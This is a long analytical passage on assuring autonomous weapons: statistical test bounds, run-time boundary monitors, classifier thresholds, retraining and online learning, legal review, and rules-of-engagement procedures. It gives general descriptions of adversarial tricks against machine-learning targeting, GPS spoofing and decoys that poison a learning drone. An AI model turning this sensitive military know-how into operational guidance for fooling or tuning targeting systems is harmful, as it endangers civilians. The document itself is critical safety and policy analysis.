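If a weapon completes *n* independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. A weapon that fails in a fraction *p* of encounters has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of completing all *n* trials without a failure. Setting that chance to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Any higher failure rate would make a clean record less than 5% likely.

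After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 1%. After 30 such trials it could be nearly 10%, and it takes 3,000 to bring the upper bound down to 0.1%. A single failure in 300 trials raises the bound from about 1% to about 1.6%.

Whether 1% is good enough depends on what the testers counted. Three hundred encounters with tanks show how often the munition misses a tank, but testers can learn how often it attacks a bus only by showing it buses. Suppose they do, and the true error rate is 1% per civilian vehicle. A munition that examines 200 civilian vehicles while circling over a town has an 87% chance of mistaking at least one for a tank, if its errors are independent. Cutting that chance to 1% would require an error rate of about 1 in 20,000, and demonstrating that rate would take some 60,000 trials without an error. Over empty steppe, the same munition might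 meet two vehicles in an hour, and 300 trials would be much more reassuring. The limit on other traffic therefore belongs in the envelope.

The bound also holds only for conditions like those in the trials, in the same proportions. Suppose testers run 290 trials in clear weather and ten in snow, and the munition never fails in clear weather but fails one time in five in snow. It has an 11% chance of passing all 300. If it did, the testers would report a failure rate below 1%, but a force fighting in snow would see a rate of 20%. Spreading the trials evenly would leave too few for each set of conditions. Three terrains, two lighting conditions and five kinds of weather make 30 combinations, so each would get ten trials, and ten trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as 26%.

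Repeating a trial under the same conditions also adds little evidence. Three hundred passes over the same parked tank on one afternoon are closer to one trial than to 300, because whatever let the munition recognise the tank on the first pass is still present on the later ones. Simulation can supply tens of thousands of varied encounters at low cost, and the US Department of Defense wants automated tools such as simulation used whenever feasible to check later software changes. But the bound then applies only to the simulated world, and someone still has to show that simulated snow, for example, affects the sensor as real snow does.

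### What an enemy does to the figure

Random trials measure how often a weapon fails when nobody is trying to make it fail, but an enemy will look for the failures. If one vehicle marking in 10,000 confuses the weapon, testers who try markings at random will probably never find it. An enemy who finds it can paint it on every vehicle, raising the failure rate from almost zero to almost 100 percent without any change in the weapon.

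Kwik explains why machine learning is easier to fool than older technology. The software relies on patterns in its training data, which may be unrelated to what a person would notice. It might recognise a vehicle through heavy snow but make a fatal error because of a bumper sticker. In 2017 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology printed a plastic turtle that Google's image classifier labelled a rifle from every angle, with about 90% certainty. In 2019 the Chinese company Tencent hid a pattern in a broadcast on a roadside screen and set off the windscreen wipers of passing Teslas. Neither trick required access to the target's software while it was running. On a battlefield, soldiers might wear patches that make a weapon classify them as civilians, or hang banners that draw its fire onto buildings.

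The US Department of Defense accounts for this by including jamming, spoofing and decoys in its definition of failure. It also requires tests against enemy countermeasures, which are useful because specialists trying to fool the weapon will find more weaknesses than random trials would reveal. But a clean result means only that those specialists found nothing in the time they had. Monitoring continues after fielding and also covers the incoming data and how forces use the weapon. It is probably the more important safeguard, because the enemy keeps looking for weaknesses after the tests end.

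According to Kwik, enemy countermeasures do not reduce an attacking force's duties to distinguish civilians and take precautions. He argues, though, that the main responsibility for precautions should sometimes pass to whoever planted the deception, depending on how foreseeable the harm was. If an enemy causes a weapon to misidentify handbags as rifles beside a busy market, the enemy may be the one conducting an attack. The force that owns the weapon should still account for known tricks when it sets the envelope. A commander who hears that the enemy has found a pattern that fools the munition can no longer rely on the munition's test results.

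### Enforcing time and area

The weapon itself has to enforce some of its limits, because a limit in a manual can't control a munition already in the air. A US Department of Defense rule depends on this. It requires a weapon that can't finish its engagements within the intended time and area, or within other relevant environmental and operational constraints, to break off or get operator input before continuing. If jamming has cut the link to the operator, the weapon can only break off, and testing has to provide "sufficient confidence" that it will.

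Engineers can meet the requirement by putting a simple monitor over a complex controller, an arrangement called run-time assurance. The controller flies the munition and searches for tanks, and may contain a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers. The monitor is a small, separate program that reads the clock, position and fuel level several times a second. When the munition is about to cross a limit, the monitor takes over and runs a basic routine, such as locking the warhead and turning away. Engineers can check a program this small line by line, or prove mathematically that it always takes over when its readings reach the limit. Doing the same for the network would be far harder.

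The monitor has to act before the munition reaches the boundary. A munition flying straight at the boundary at 50 metres a second and banking at 30 degrees needs about 440 metres to turn parallel to it. Adding 100 metres for navigation error and 50 for a one-second delay, the monitor has to start the turn almost 600 metres inside the permitted area. Similarly, if nothing may explode after 06:00, the last dive has to begin early enough to finish by then.

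A sharp threshold can make a signal unstable. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions*, describe a display that turns green above 50% and red below it, so tiny fluctuations around 50% keep changing its colour. The remedy is to use different thresholds for switching on and switching off, which engineers call hysteresis. A munition that lost permission to attack near the boundary would then regain it only once it was well inside again.

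The proof covers the monitor's program but not the accuracy of its readings. An enemy who transmits false satellite signals could make the munition calculate that it is inside its area when it is kilometres outside. Comparing the satellite position with the munition's own motion sensors helps, at least for a while. The monitor also can't judge whether the network has recognised a tank correctly, because it would have to recognise tanks itself and would then be as hard to check as the network.

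### Noticing unfamiliar conditions

A system can't tell from the time or its location that it is facing snow or an unfamiliar vehicle. Engineers can add software that compares sensor data with the training data and flags large differences. The network's own confidence is a poor substitute for this check. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, warns that a targeting algorithm outside its training conditions will produce confident but wrong answers, and that neither operators nor current systems can reliably catch these failures as they happen.

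Even a good detector of unfamiliar scenes forces a choice between false alarms and missed scenes. Suppose it flags 95% of unfamiliar scenes and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones, and that one scene in 100 is unfamiliar. Out of 10,000 scenes, it correctly flags 95, misses five and raises 495 false alarms. A crew that has to deal with all 590 flags will soon want a less sensitive setting, which would miss more unfamiliar scenes.

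Larwood and colleagues expect this kind of trouble in civil air traffic control. In their hypothetical example, an AI system advises controllers on the order of landings, and data at the edge of its envelope degrade the advice until the controllers cannot make sense of it. After a few such episodes, the controllers may ignore the system even when it is right, or follow it without understanding it. The researchers suggest a warning when the system nears the edge of its domain, but concede that the edge could be hard to detect. They also suggest designing for a wider domain than expected, to leave a safety margin. They consider it an open research question how to validate such a domain at all.

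### What to do at the edge

A self-driving car can pull over when it leaves the conditions it was designed for, but weapons have no equivalent manoeuvre that is safe in every case. The right response depends on the weapon and on what it is defending or attacking.

| Response | Where it suits | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the operator | A drone with a working link and minutes to spare | Jamming cuts the link, or the operator has no better view than the drone |
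| Return | A reusable drone with enough fuel | The enemy follows it to the launch site; a one-way munition has nowhere to land |
| Stop attacking | A munition hunting for targets that can wait | A ship's gun stops while a missile is on its way |
| Come down or self-destruct | A one-way munition over empty ground | People are underneath |

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that a military system may have to act without communications, faster than a commander can intervene and alongside allied forces. In those conditions the system can't rely on asking a human what to do, so someone has to choose another default before launch. A weapon that attacks should normally stop by default, because stopping usually means a missed opportunity. A ship's gun is a harder case because the crew may die if it stops firing. Its designers may reasonably let it keep firing at the edge of its envelope, provided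 the sea around it is clear.

Testers need to try these responses as thoroughly as the attack. The US Department of Defense calls a system's status at a given moment its "operating state", and uses "state transition matrix" for a record of how the system can move between states. Searching, attacking and returning could each be a state. A munition that reliably returns from a search may be unable to break off a dive, and its crew needs to know the point after which nothing can stop it.

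### The legal review

The envelope also affects what lawyers can approve. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but the US Department of Defense requires legal reviews when it acquires or modifies these weapons.

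Reviewers must first ask whether the weapon is unlawful wherever a force uses it. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023) includes the ban on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature among the legal limits on autonomous weapons. A weapon is indiscriminate by nature if no user can direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects as the law requires. Most autonomous weapons would pass this test because a force could use them lawfully somewhere, such as an empty stretch of sea. Most of the review therefore concerns the stated conditions of use.

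If the service describes the tank-hunting munition's purpose as "land operations", the lawyers have to consider towns, refugees and farm traffic, for which they have no test results. If the service instead submits the list of limits above, they can compare each limit with the evidence and approve the munition for open country only. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues more generally that AI systems should be judged by their intended use and foreseeable effects instead of the hardware that trained them, since the same model may be harmless in one role and a weapon in another.

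This dependence is also a weakness, because reviewers assess the use that the service expects, not every possible misuse. A commander who sends the munition into a town takes it outside both the envelope and the legal review, even though the weapon and its paperwork look the same. No advance review can settle proportionality, the rule against attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage, because the harm and the advantage depend on who and what is there at the time.

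Engineers and lawyers also have trouble understanding each other. Kwik observes that many developers of these weapons lack legal expertise and struggle to turn the law into specifications, while reviewers may overlook important factors. An engineer can't build "distinguish civilians from combatants" into a weapon, but can build in a stand-in such as "do not attack a vehicle within 200 metres of a building". That rule would spare a tank parked beside a barn, and it would allow an attack on a family car in a field if the software mistook the car for a tank. The reviewer has to decide whether the stand-in is close enough to the law, and in which places.

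### Limits the machine cannot check

People write the envelope, so any weapon that stays inside it is arguably under human control. Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, takes a similar view in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*. He argues that experienced operators who know the law can use such weapons lawfully, with the help of good design and control measures. The Dutch human factors researcher Jan Maarten Schraagen (2024) holds in *Bounded Autonomy* that machines are only ever autonomous within bounds.

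A munition that can't leave a ten-kilometre square or fly past 06:00 is under tighter control than one whose operator has half a second to veto an attack. But a limit gives the commander very little control if the commander doesn't know whether it will hold. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, an earlier article by Kwik, treats control of the context as one of five elements, along with awareness, the choice and preparation of the weapon, predictability and accountability. In that scheme, control depends first on knowledge, and a commander can predict what the weapon will do only by knowing both the weapon and the place.

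Many limits depend on facts that the weapon's sensors can't detect, such as whether a ceasefire is in effect. The weapon can compare its position with a map and the time with a deadline, and it can partly estimate visibility, but it can't reliably establish that no civilians are present. A heat sensor can detect a person in a field but not a family in a cellar, and it can't distinguish a farmer from a soldier out of uniform. Confirming that an area has no civilians is also harder than detecting one, because the sensors would have to cover the whole area at once.

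If the envelope includes the condition "no civilians present", the machine doesn't enforce it. The condition records what somebody believed at launch, and that belief gets less reliable as time passes. Suppose that reconnaissance finds an area empty and that civilians enter it at random, on average once every five hours. The chance that at least one group arrives is about 6% during a 20-minute flight and 70% during a six-hour flight, even though the weapon, the target profile and the commander's honest belief are the same in both cases.

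A force can deal with this by having the weapon rely on something it can sense in place of what it can't. A short time limit keeps the reconnaissance current, and a small area lets another drone watch all of it. Barriers and warnings can keep people out if the force controls the ground. The commander can also help by setting narrower limits for a single mission. These measures reduce how often the weapon would need to recognise civilians, though they don't enable it to do so.

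Where no such substitute exists, a person has to keep checking that the condition holds and be able to stop the weapon if it doesn't. Nobody can do this after launching a munition without a data link, so its envelope should exclude places where civilians are likely to appear during the flight, even if the munition can reliably recognise tanks there.

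## Training data and software updates

To build a munition that recognises tanks by machine learning, developers show a neural network thousands of labelled images and adjust its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. The software contains no written description of a tank. Senior officials may approve a target profile of three tank models, but what the munition attacks depends on which images the developers collected, how people labelled them and how strong a match the software requires. Developers can later change all of these without changing the wording of the operational envelope.

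### Classes and labels

Developers first choose the classes into which the network can sort objects. If the only classes are "tank" and "other", an ambulance is in the same class as a boulder. With a separate class for ambulances, testers can measure how often the munition mistakes one for a tank, and engineers can program it to break off an attack when an ambulance is near. Developers must also define what belongs in each class. A burnt-out wreck still has the shape of a tank, and so does a tank whose crew is climbing out to surrender. If the labelling instructions count both as tanks, munitions will be wasted on wrecks and may kill surrendering soldiers, whom the law protects.

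Labellers then draw a box around each vehicle and pick its class. A labeller who can't tell whether a shape under a net is a tank or a haystack may call it a tank, which trains the network to treat doubtful shapes as targets. The labeller can avoid this by discarding the image, but if testers also discard doubtful images, they test the munition only on easy ones.

*Beyond accuracy* (2026) found this effect in civilian software. The study used a language model to sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers in parliament into 21 policy topics. Leaving out the disputed questions raised the reported accuracy, though the model had not improved. The proportion of answers flagged for human review also depended on how the model's scores were extracted.

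The AutoPractices Project advises organisations to document who selects, labels and evaluates training data, and which region the data cover. The British Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually known as JSP 936, applies to all defence projects that include AI. Under this policy, developers should show that their data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate, including how well bounding boxes and labels match the objects. The policy uses "should" for good practice and "must" for obligations.

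Balancing the data also affects what the munition attacks. The Ministry of Defence notes that developers may need to over-represent rare classes so that the network learns to recognise them. Suppose they train the munition on equal numbers of tanks and civilian vehicles, and it reports 90% confidence that an object is a tank. That figure holds only where tanks and civilian vehicles are equally common. On a road with 100 civilian vehicles for every tank, odds of 9 to 1 in favour become 9 to 100, and the chance that the object is a tank falls to about 8%. Developers can correct for this only if they know what traffic to expect.

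### Moving the threshold

The munition attacks when the network's match score for an object exceeds a threshold. Suppose scores run from 0 to 100, tanks average 80 and civilian vehicles 40, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. Over several weeks, a force's munitions examine 100 tanks and 1,000 civilian vehicles and attack every one that scores above the threshold.

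| Threshold | Tanks missed | Civilian vehicles matched | Tanks attacked | Civilian vehicles attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 16% | 0.13% | 84 | 1 |
| 65 | 7% | 0.6% | 93 | 6 |
| 60 | 2% | 2.3% | 98 | 23 |

Crews complain that the munitions fly past tanks, so an engineer lowers the threshold from 70 to 65 in the next software version. The munitions now attack nine more tanks and about five more civilian vehicles. The target profile, rules of engagement and mission orders have not changed, and no commander has ordered anyone to accept more risk to civilians.

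Every threshold implies an exchange rate between the two mistakes. Let *r* be the number of civilian vehicles the munitions meet for each tank, and *w* the number of missed tanks that somebody considers as bad as one attack on a civilian vehicle. Lowering the threshold pays, on those terms, until a further step would add one civilian vehicle for every *w* tanks gained. With these score curves, that point is

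*t* = 60 + 2.5 ln(*rw*).

With ten civilian vehicles for each tank, a threshold of 70 corresponds to a *w* of about 5.5, and a threshold of 65 to about 0.7. By lowering the threshold from 70 to 65, the engineer has treated hitting a civilian vehicle as less serious than missing a tank. Near a town, with 100 civilian vehicles for each tank, the same change would lead the system to attack nine more tanks and almost 50 more civilian vehicles. The threshold there would have to be about 76 to keep *w* at 5.5.

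What testers count as an error also matters. The US Department of Defense defines an unintended engagement as force used against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. Missing a tank is not an unintended engagement, but a project team that judges versions by overall accuracy gives both mistakes the same weight. Testers also have to decide how to count a strike in which the munition mistakes an ammunition lorry for a tank and destroys it. The lorry is a lawful target, but counting the strike as a success would hide a fault that could later kill a civilian lorry driver.

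Under JSP 936, developers should justify and document their design settings and the performance measures they use to tune a system. The change in threshold from 70 to 65 would then be on record, but an engineer could justify it by citing the extra tanks detected. The officials who approve the weapon are better placed to decide how many false matches to accept for each extra tank, because they answer for the use of force. They could approve a maximum rate of false matches for each type of civilian vehicle and for the expected traffic, and leave the engineer to find a threshold that meets it.

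### Retraining inside the same envelope

Suppose the enemy starts hiding tanks under nets, and the munition misses many of them. Developers collect images of netted tanks and retrain the network. The envelope still lists the same tank models, open country and a 60-minute flight. These invented results compare the versions on the same 1,000 images:

| Test images | Old version correct | New version correct |
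|---|---|---|
| 600 uncovered tanks | 570 (95%) | 570 (95%) |
| 200 netted tanks | 120 (60%) | 180 (90%) |
| 200 tractors | 198 (99%) | 188 (94%) |
| All 1,000 | 888 (89%) | 938 (94%) |

Overall accuracy has risen by five percentage points, but the munition now misidentifies 6% of tractors, up from 1%. Retraining adjusts numbers that the network uses for every kind of object, so training on images of nets can make it worse at recognizing tractors. Engineers call severe cases of this catastrophic forgetting.

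The Ministry of Defence requires tests of both existing and new behaviour after an update, partly to catch this. Repeating the earlier tests (regression testing) would expose the problem with tractors if those tests included enough tractors and the testers reported the results for them separately. But the more often developers reuse the same test images, the less reliable the results are. If they try 20 versions and keep the one that scores best, they have partly fitted the network to the test. The ministry therefore requires separate sets of training, test and verification data, and a separate team uses the verification data to check the finished model. Flight trials of the old version are also weaker evidence for the new one, because the 3/*n* bound on the failure rate applies to the software that flew.

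Behaviour can also change without retraining. The ministry requires a new demonstration of satisfactory performance after a substantive change to the system that hosts the AI, such as a new processor or operating system. A slower processor might leave the munition time to examine two images of a vehicle instead of ten. Assaad and Hepworth (2025), in *A systems engineering lifecycle approach to responsible AI*, add that a platform that works alone may fail once it is connected to others. If a reconnaissance drone passes likely targets to the munition, an update to the drone changes what the munition examines.

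### Learning during use

Engineers can test a fixed version of the software, and an official can approve it before crews receive it. A system with online learning keeps adjusting its neural network after deployment, so its software may differ from the tested version by the time the weapon attacks. A one-way munition has little chance to learn because it destroys itself, but a reusable drone could learn from every flight.

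If ten such drones enter service with identical software, after a month each will have learned from data collected on different roads, so investigators who find a fault in one can't assume that the others share it. If a drone counts every uncorrected strike as a correct match, an attack on one tractor makes an attack on the next more likely. An enemy who understood this could place decoys along the drone's route to train it to misidentify targets.

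The AutoPractices Project warns that online learning makes a system's behaviour less predictable and raises the risk of unintended consequences. It recommends closer monitoring in operation and reviews, including legal ones, before and after deployment. Users should evaluate and document what changes as a system collects data and retrains, and pass the results to testers. Under JSP 936, project plans should cover how to control online learning and maintain confidence in the system. Where people and AI learn from each other in training, each team must have its own assurance, because a drone that has worked safely with one crew may have adapted to that crew's habits.

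A force can avoid much of this by collecting data in the field and training elsewhere. Engineers check the drones' recordings, retrain one network and test it before sending the same version to every unit. This delays each improvement, and a unit cut off from its base has to keep the old version. For a weapon that attacks without further approval, the delay seems worth accepting, because if the weapon learned in the field, no person would decide to adopt its new behaviour.

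### Testing and approval after a change

Both the American directive and the British policy require action after a change:

| Change | US Department of Defense | Ministry of Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained network in the same role | Test that "critical safety features" have not degraded | Test existing and new behaviour; the risk owner must have the information to understand the risks before reuse |
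| New or revised operating state, such as a new search mode | Test that state, as the operational test director directs; a change in how the system moves between states may require retesting the whole system | Show that the system meets its requirements across its operating conditions |
| Substantially different algorithm, mission, environment, targets or enemy countermeasures | New senior approval if the change takes a reviewed weapon outside its earlier approval | New ethical risk assessment if a material change suggests a different level of risk |
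| Learning during use | No separate rule; changes to the system need testing | Processes to maintain acceptable behaviour and manage changes in risk |

The US Department of Defense directive does not define "critical safety features". The program that turns the munition back at its boundary is obviously one. A team could easily leave the match threshold off its list of these features, although the threshold affects how many civilian vehicles the munition attacks.

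The directive also does not specify who decides whether a change is "substantial". The military service that owns the weapon must submit it when it needs approval, so in practice the service makes the first judgment, and deciding that a change is substantial delays its own programme. The service may ask the department's working group for advice but does not have to. The directive requires a written record of an exemption from senior review, but not of a judgment that an update is too small to reopen an approval.

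In Britain, a project must repeat its ethical risk assessment when material changes suggest a different overall risk, though the project team may be the first to judge whether a change is material. The risk rating that remains after safeguards determines who approves the project. The organisation that runs it can deal with minor and moderate risks, but a critical one goes to the Second Permanent Under Secretary, a senior civil servant, or exceptionally to ministers. Each major British defence organisation has appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee compliance, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. The Ministry of Defence describes JSP 936 as in many ways an "aiming point", because many of the supporting tools are still in development. Projects that can't yet comply should understand the risk and plan how to comply.

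Small updates can add up to a large change. Eight updates that each raise the rate of false matches by 10% will more than double it, even if nobody considers any single increase substantial. The American directive guards against this in principle, because it compares a modified weapon with the one that officials approved. For the comparison to work, the programme office has to keep the approved version and its test results, and measure each update against them instead of against the previous version.

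The same evidence supports a new legal review. Lawyers who approved the munition for open country relied on tests in which it misclassified 1% of tractors. Once the error rate is 6%, their conclusion may no longer hold, even for the same intended use. The US Department of Defense requires legal reviews of modifications as well as new weapons, but lawyers could hardly repeat a full review for every software patch.

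*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), written for the US Department of Defense, suggests a way to limit how many updates need a full review. It organises evidence under explicit "assurance claims" and has a phase for maintaining assurance during operations. One claim might be that the munition mistakes no more than one tractor in 1,000 for a target. An update that broke the claim would go back to the lawyers and senior officials, while one that left every claim intact could go ahead after testing. The scheme only catches problems that a claim covers, so a force that had never made one about tractors would have no reason to stop an update that led the munition to target more of them.

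### Pressure for speed

In Ukraine, both sides change their drones and jammers faster than peacetime procurement can keep up with. When the British government announced a drone agreement with Ukraine in June 2025, it said the technology was changing about every six weeks on average. If testing and approval take ten weeks, the enemy has probably changed equipment at least once by the time crews receive the software.

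An outdated model is also dangerous, because the things it has to recognise change while the network stays the same. If farmers start covering tractors with nets to protect them from drones, last year's version may attack more of them each week, and it stays in service while its replacement awaits approval. Buying software faster is only part of the answer. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, from the American think tank CSIS, cautions that recent British reforms have sped up procurement without necessarily addressing what is unusual about AI, and that telling whether AI works as intended takes specialist judgment. In *The Need for A Lifecycle Approach to AI-Enhanced Autonomy*, Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, expects each advance to provoke a countermeasure and any lead to be temporary. He wants plans for updating these systems in contested areas. War on the Rocks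 predicts that small uncrewed platforms with lighter assurance requirements will improve faster than crewed ones and eventually make them obsolete.

The Pentagon adopted much of this reasoning in *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), a Department of War instruction in force since 8 September 2026. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) The instruction covers software ranging from embedded systems to office tools. Teams must treat software as "never done" and test it continuously instead of only at the end. Managers must delegate decisions "to the lowest practical level", and small teams may make technical implementation choices within set architecture and security limits. The department still requires operational evaluation in realistic conditions, but testers must accept validated automated results as evidence if those results are realistic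 enough.

For most software, small tested changes are sensible because they are easier to correct than one large release every two years. In a weapon, however, the match threshold looks like a technical implementation choice. A team with authority to tune it could lower it from 70 to 65 in an afternoon and pass every automated test, if nobody had written a test for false matches on tractors. AI also gives reviewers less to inspect, because new data can alter a weapon's behaviour without anyone rewriting its code. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, point to AI's dependence on changing data and models.

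Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that under the instruction a person must review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, and developers remain accountable for code they produce with AI. Teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. These records would help an investigator determine when the munition's behaviour changed. The approval rule again covers the threshold only if someone has classified it as safety-critical.

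Forces can reconcile speed with re-approval by handling updates according to their effect. For an attack munition, a change that only narrows what it will strike can go out quickly after basic tests, because a mistake usually means a missed tank. A change that widens what it will strike should wait for approval unless it stays within limits officials have already set. The same rule would not suit a ship's defensive gun, because failing to engage a missile can kill the crew. While engineers work on a fix, commanders can stop using a munition near the new decoys or the netted tractors, which takes an order instead of a software release.

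Engineers can prepare an update before anyone decides to field it. War on the Rocks proposes isolated environments where they can test prototypes that use live mission data but cannot affect the real system. A new network could run there for a week beside the approved one, and reviewers would examine the vehicles for which the two gave different outputs. This would show the size of the change better than counting altered lines of code.

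### What crews and commanders need to know

An update can make a crew's experience misleading. Operators who have watched the munition ignore tractors on 50 flights will reasonably launch it over farmland, and the controls may not warn them that the new version misidentifies six times as many tractors. A new crew might be more careful.

A US Department of Defense directive requires the services to certify that operators have been trained in a system's capabilities, and to review that training periodically so that operators and commanders understand how the autonomy works and where it fails. The directive doesn't require a new certification after a software update, and a periodic review could easily come several versions late. The AutoPractices Project recommends adapting training whenever a system changes. It also notes that a stable interface is easier to predict. This is a reason to keep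 the same controls when the software behind them changes, provided operators learn about the change some other way.

Britain brings users in earlier. The Ministry of Defence requires projects to involve them in testing after a system has been retrained. Their own training should help them judge how far to trust the system, and should include unusual cases in which a team must fall back on other ways of working. Assaad and Hepworth would extend user training to maintainers, safety staff, designers and developers, and would test whether it has worked. Maintainers matter because they load the software, and a hurried update may leave a unit with updated and outdated munitions in the same crate.

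Shanahan wants operators to know a system's operating envelope, limitations and failure modes, and how and when to intervene. He also argues that forces should never use advanced AI for the first time in combat. Applied to updates, that rule would require at least a trial flight or an exercise with each significant new version, which a unit at the front may find hard to arrange. A short notice with each version could cover the minimum:

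- which munitions have the new version and how to check
- what the developers changed and why
- which mistakes are now more or less common, by type of object and amount of traffic
- whether any limit in the envelope has moved
- how to go back to the previous version

The commander needs the third item most, because it affects whether an attack is lawful in a particular place. A commander who launches a munition set at 65 while relying on test results for 70 chooses the time and area of the attack without knowing the risk to other traffic. Until the notice arrives, the unit should keep using the version it trained on or confine the new one to areas where a false match would lead it to hit only wrecks or empty fields.

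## Rules of engagement: who writes them, who may change them, and what a machine may do with them

Even a munition with approved software and a clean test record may attack only when the rules of engagement (ROE) permit it. Political and military authorities write these rules for people, who read them with some idea of what their government wants. A machine can follow them only after somebody has turned them into settings, and that person's choices affect what the rules mean in practice.

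### What the rules contain

Governments usually keep the rules for real operations secret, so the best public guides to their form are model rules. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) offers a menu of numbered rules that any country can use. Each rule permits or prohibits something, and many have blanks for the drafter to fill. For example, Rule 23 D permits warning shots, and Rule 50 B prohibits approaching within a stated distance of a stated area.

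The law sets the outer limit of the rules of engagement, and policy and military aims usually make them stricter. The proportionality rule tolerates some civilian harm, for example, but a government may forbid any attack in which such harm is foreseeable. *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter in an American handbook for military lawyers, gives other reasons for making the rules stricter than the law. Leaders may choose not to use a weapon in order to influence world opinion, or hold troops back so that an opponent doesn't feel forced to shoot first.

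The rules also determine whether forces may attack people for belonging to an enemy force or only for what they do. Once the proper authority has declared an enemy force hostile, American units may attack its members on sight unless they have surrendered or are too sick or wounded to fight. Units may attack anyone else only in response to a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, meaning a threat of imminent force. Attacks on a declared hostile force are easier to automate, because engineers can build a target profile for a type of tank more easily than for a threat.

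Countries disagree about what forces may do when no rule covers a situation. Under the Sanremo model, a commander has no authority beyond self-defence unless a rule grants it. American commanders may generally use any available weapon or tactic unless a superior has restricted it. Unobserved artillery fire, for example, is forbidden by default under the Sanremo model but allowed by default under the American one. If an ally loaded Sanremo rules into software built on the American default, the software could wrongly permit an attack because it would treat the absence of a rule as permission.

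### How a change gets approved

The Sanremo handbook includes a worked example. A naval force is enforcing United Nations sanctions on a country called Alpha. Warships from neighbouring Bravo harass it, and Bravo lets smugglers use its territorial waters. The commander at sea wants two new rules, one allowing deadly force against anyone who uses force to interfere with the mission (20 D) and one allowing ships to enter Bravo's waters (50 F). Three kinds of message follow:

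1. The commander sends a request (ROEREQ) explaining why the force needs the rules. Requests must also set out the consequences of a refusal.
2. The commander of the multinational force replies with an authorisation (ROEAUTH). It grants 20 D but refuses 50 F, because the UN Secretary-General is pursuing diplomacy.
3. The commander at sea issues an implementation message (ROEIMP) that puts 20 D into effect for the ships. At this step a commander may add restrictions or withhold a rule that superiors have authorised.

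Every message repeats the full list of rules in force, so a ship needs to keep only the latest message. Some rules on the list are "retained", meaning a captain can't use them until a named senior commander approves. In the example, the retained rules cover firing to disable a ship and boarding one that refuses to cooperate.

The model authorisation also contains a misprint. Its opening paragraph grants rule 20 C, which was already in force, but the list below it grants 20 D. A watch officer would query the discrepancy. Software would change nothing if it read only the opening paragraph but would allow more force if it read only the list, so someone should check even a standard message before it reaches a weapon.

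American forces distribute power similarly but use a different procedure. Commanders adapt the standing rules with "supplemental measures". The measures reserved for the President, the Secretary of Defense or a combatant commander are generally permissive, while those delegated to lower commanders are only restrictive. Commanders at any level may ask for more freedom, but each headquarters above them can refuse the request. A commander who tightens rules that the Secretary has approved must notify the Secretary. Strict rules can also cause harm, for instance by leaving a unit unable to do its job.

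Cole and colleagues likewise allow commanders to restrict the rules they receive, but not to let their forces exceed them. In both systems, commanders at almost any level can tighten a rule, but only whoever holds the authority can loosen it.

NATO members place national limits, called "caveats", on their own forces (Euronews, 2025). In Afghanistan, some allies restricted where their troops could go and which weapons they could use, and a senior national officer often had to get permission from home before joining a new operation. The Sanremo handbook recommends a chart of such differences. In its four-nation sample, two nations allow warning shots freely, one requires permission from a higher authority and one forbids them. An uncrewed patrol boat handed from one of these nations' navies to another might need new settings before it could continue the same patrol.

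### Hold, tight and free

Air defence crews may have only seconds to apply the rules, so commanders condense them into a weapons control status:

- **Weapons hold:** fire only in self-defence or on a formal order.
- **Weapons tight:** fire only at aircraft identified as hostile.
- **Weapons free:** fire at any aircraft not identified as friendly.

The choice between weapons tight and weapons free determines whether a crew may fire at unidentified aircraft. If a radar shows 25 friendly aircraft, three hostile ones and 12 unidentified ones, a crew under weapons hold may not fire at any of them unless it is attacked or ordered to. Under weapons tight it may fire at the three hostile aircraft, and under weapons free it may also fire at the 12 unidentified ones. Weapons free makes sense when enemy missiles are arriving and friendly aircraft have left the area, but it would be reckless near a busy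 airport.

Commanders can set different statuses for different areas or types of aircraft, such as free for drones and tight for helicopters. A local commander can generally tighten the status set by higher command but can't loosen it.

Engineers can build these statuses into a weapon as a simple switch. But the switch does little to determine which aircraft a crew may shoot down until the system has classified each one as friendly, hostile or unknown. The system may base this classification on an aircraft's replies to coded radio signals and on its speed, height and route. Whoever writes the classification rules therefore helps determine how many aircraft a crew may shoot down under weapons tight.

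### From words to settings

Turning a rule into settings takes several decisions. Staff fill in its blanks, and engineers choose something the weapon can measure, add a margin for error and decide what happens when a reading is missing. Then they test the result. Some rules survive this process much better than others, as these Sanremo examples show:

| Rule | Possible setting | What the setting leaves open |
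|---|---|---|
| Keep a stated distance from an area (50 B) | A boundary on a map, with a margin | Whether the map is current |
| Identify a target by a stated number of means (31 C) | A minimum number of sensors that agree | Whether the sensors are likely to make the same mistake |
| Attack declared hostile forces in an area (30 A) | A target profile and a boundary | Who has surrendered or is wounded |
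| No unobserved artillery fire in populated areas (27 A) | A map of towns and a required video link | Where people are today, and whether a drone's camera counts as an observer |
| Use force in unit self-defence (11 C) | Speed and range limits for incoming missiles | Whether a person or vehicle intends to attack |

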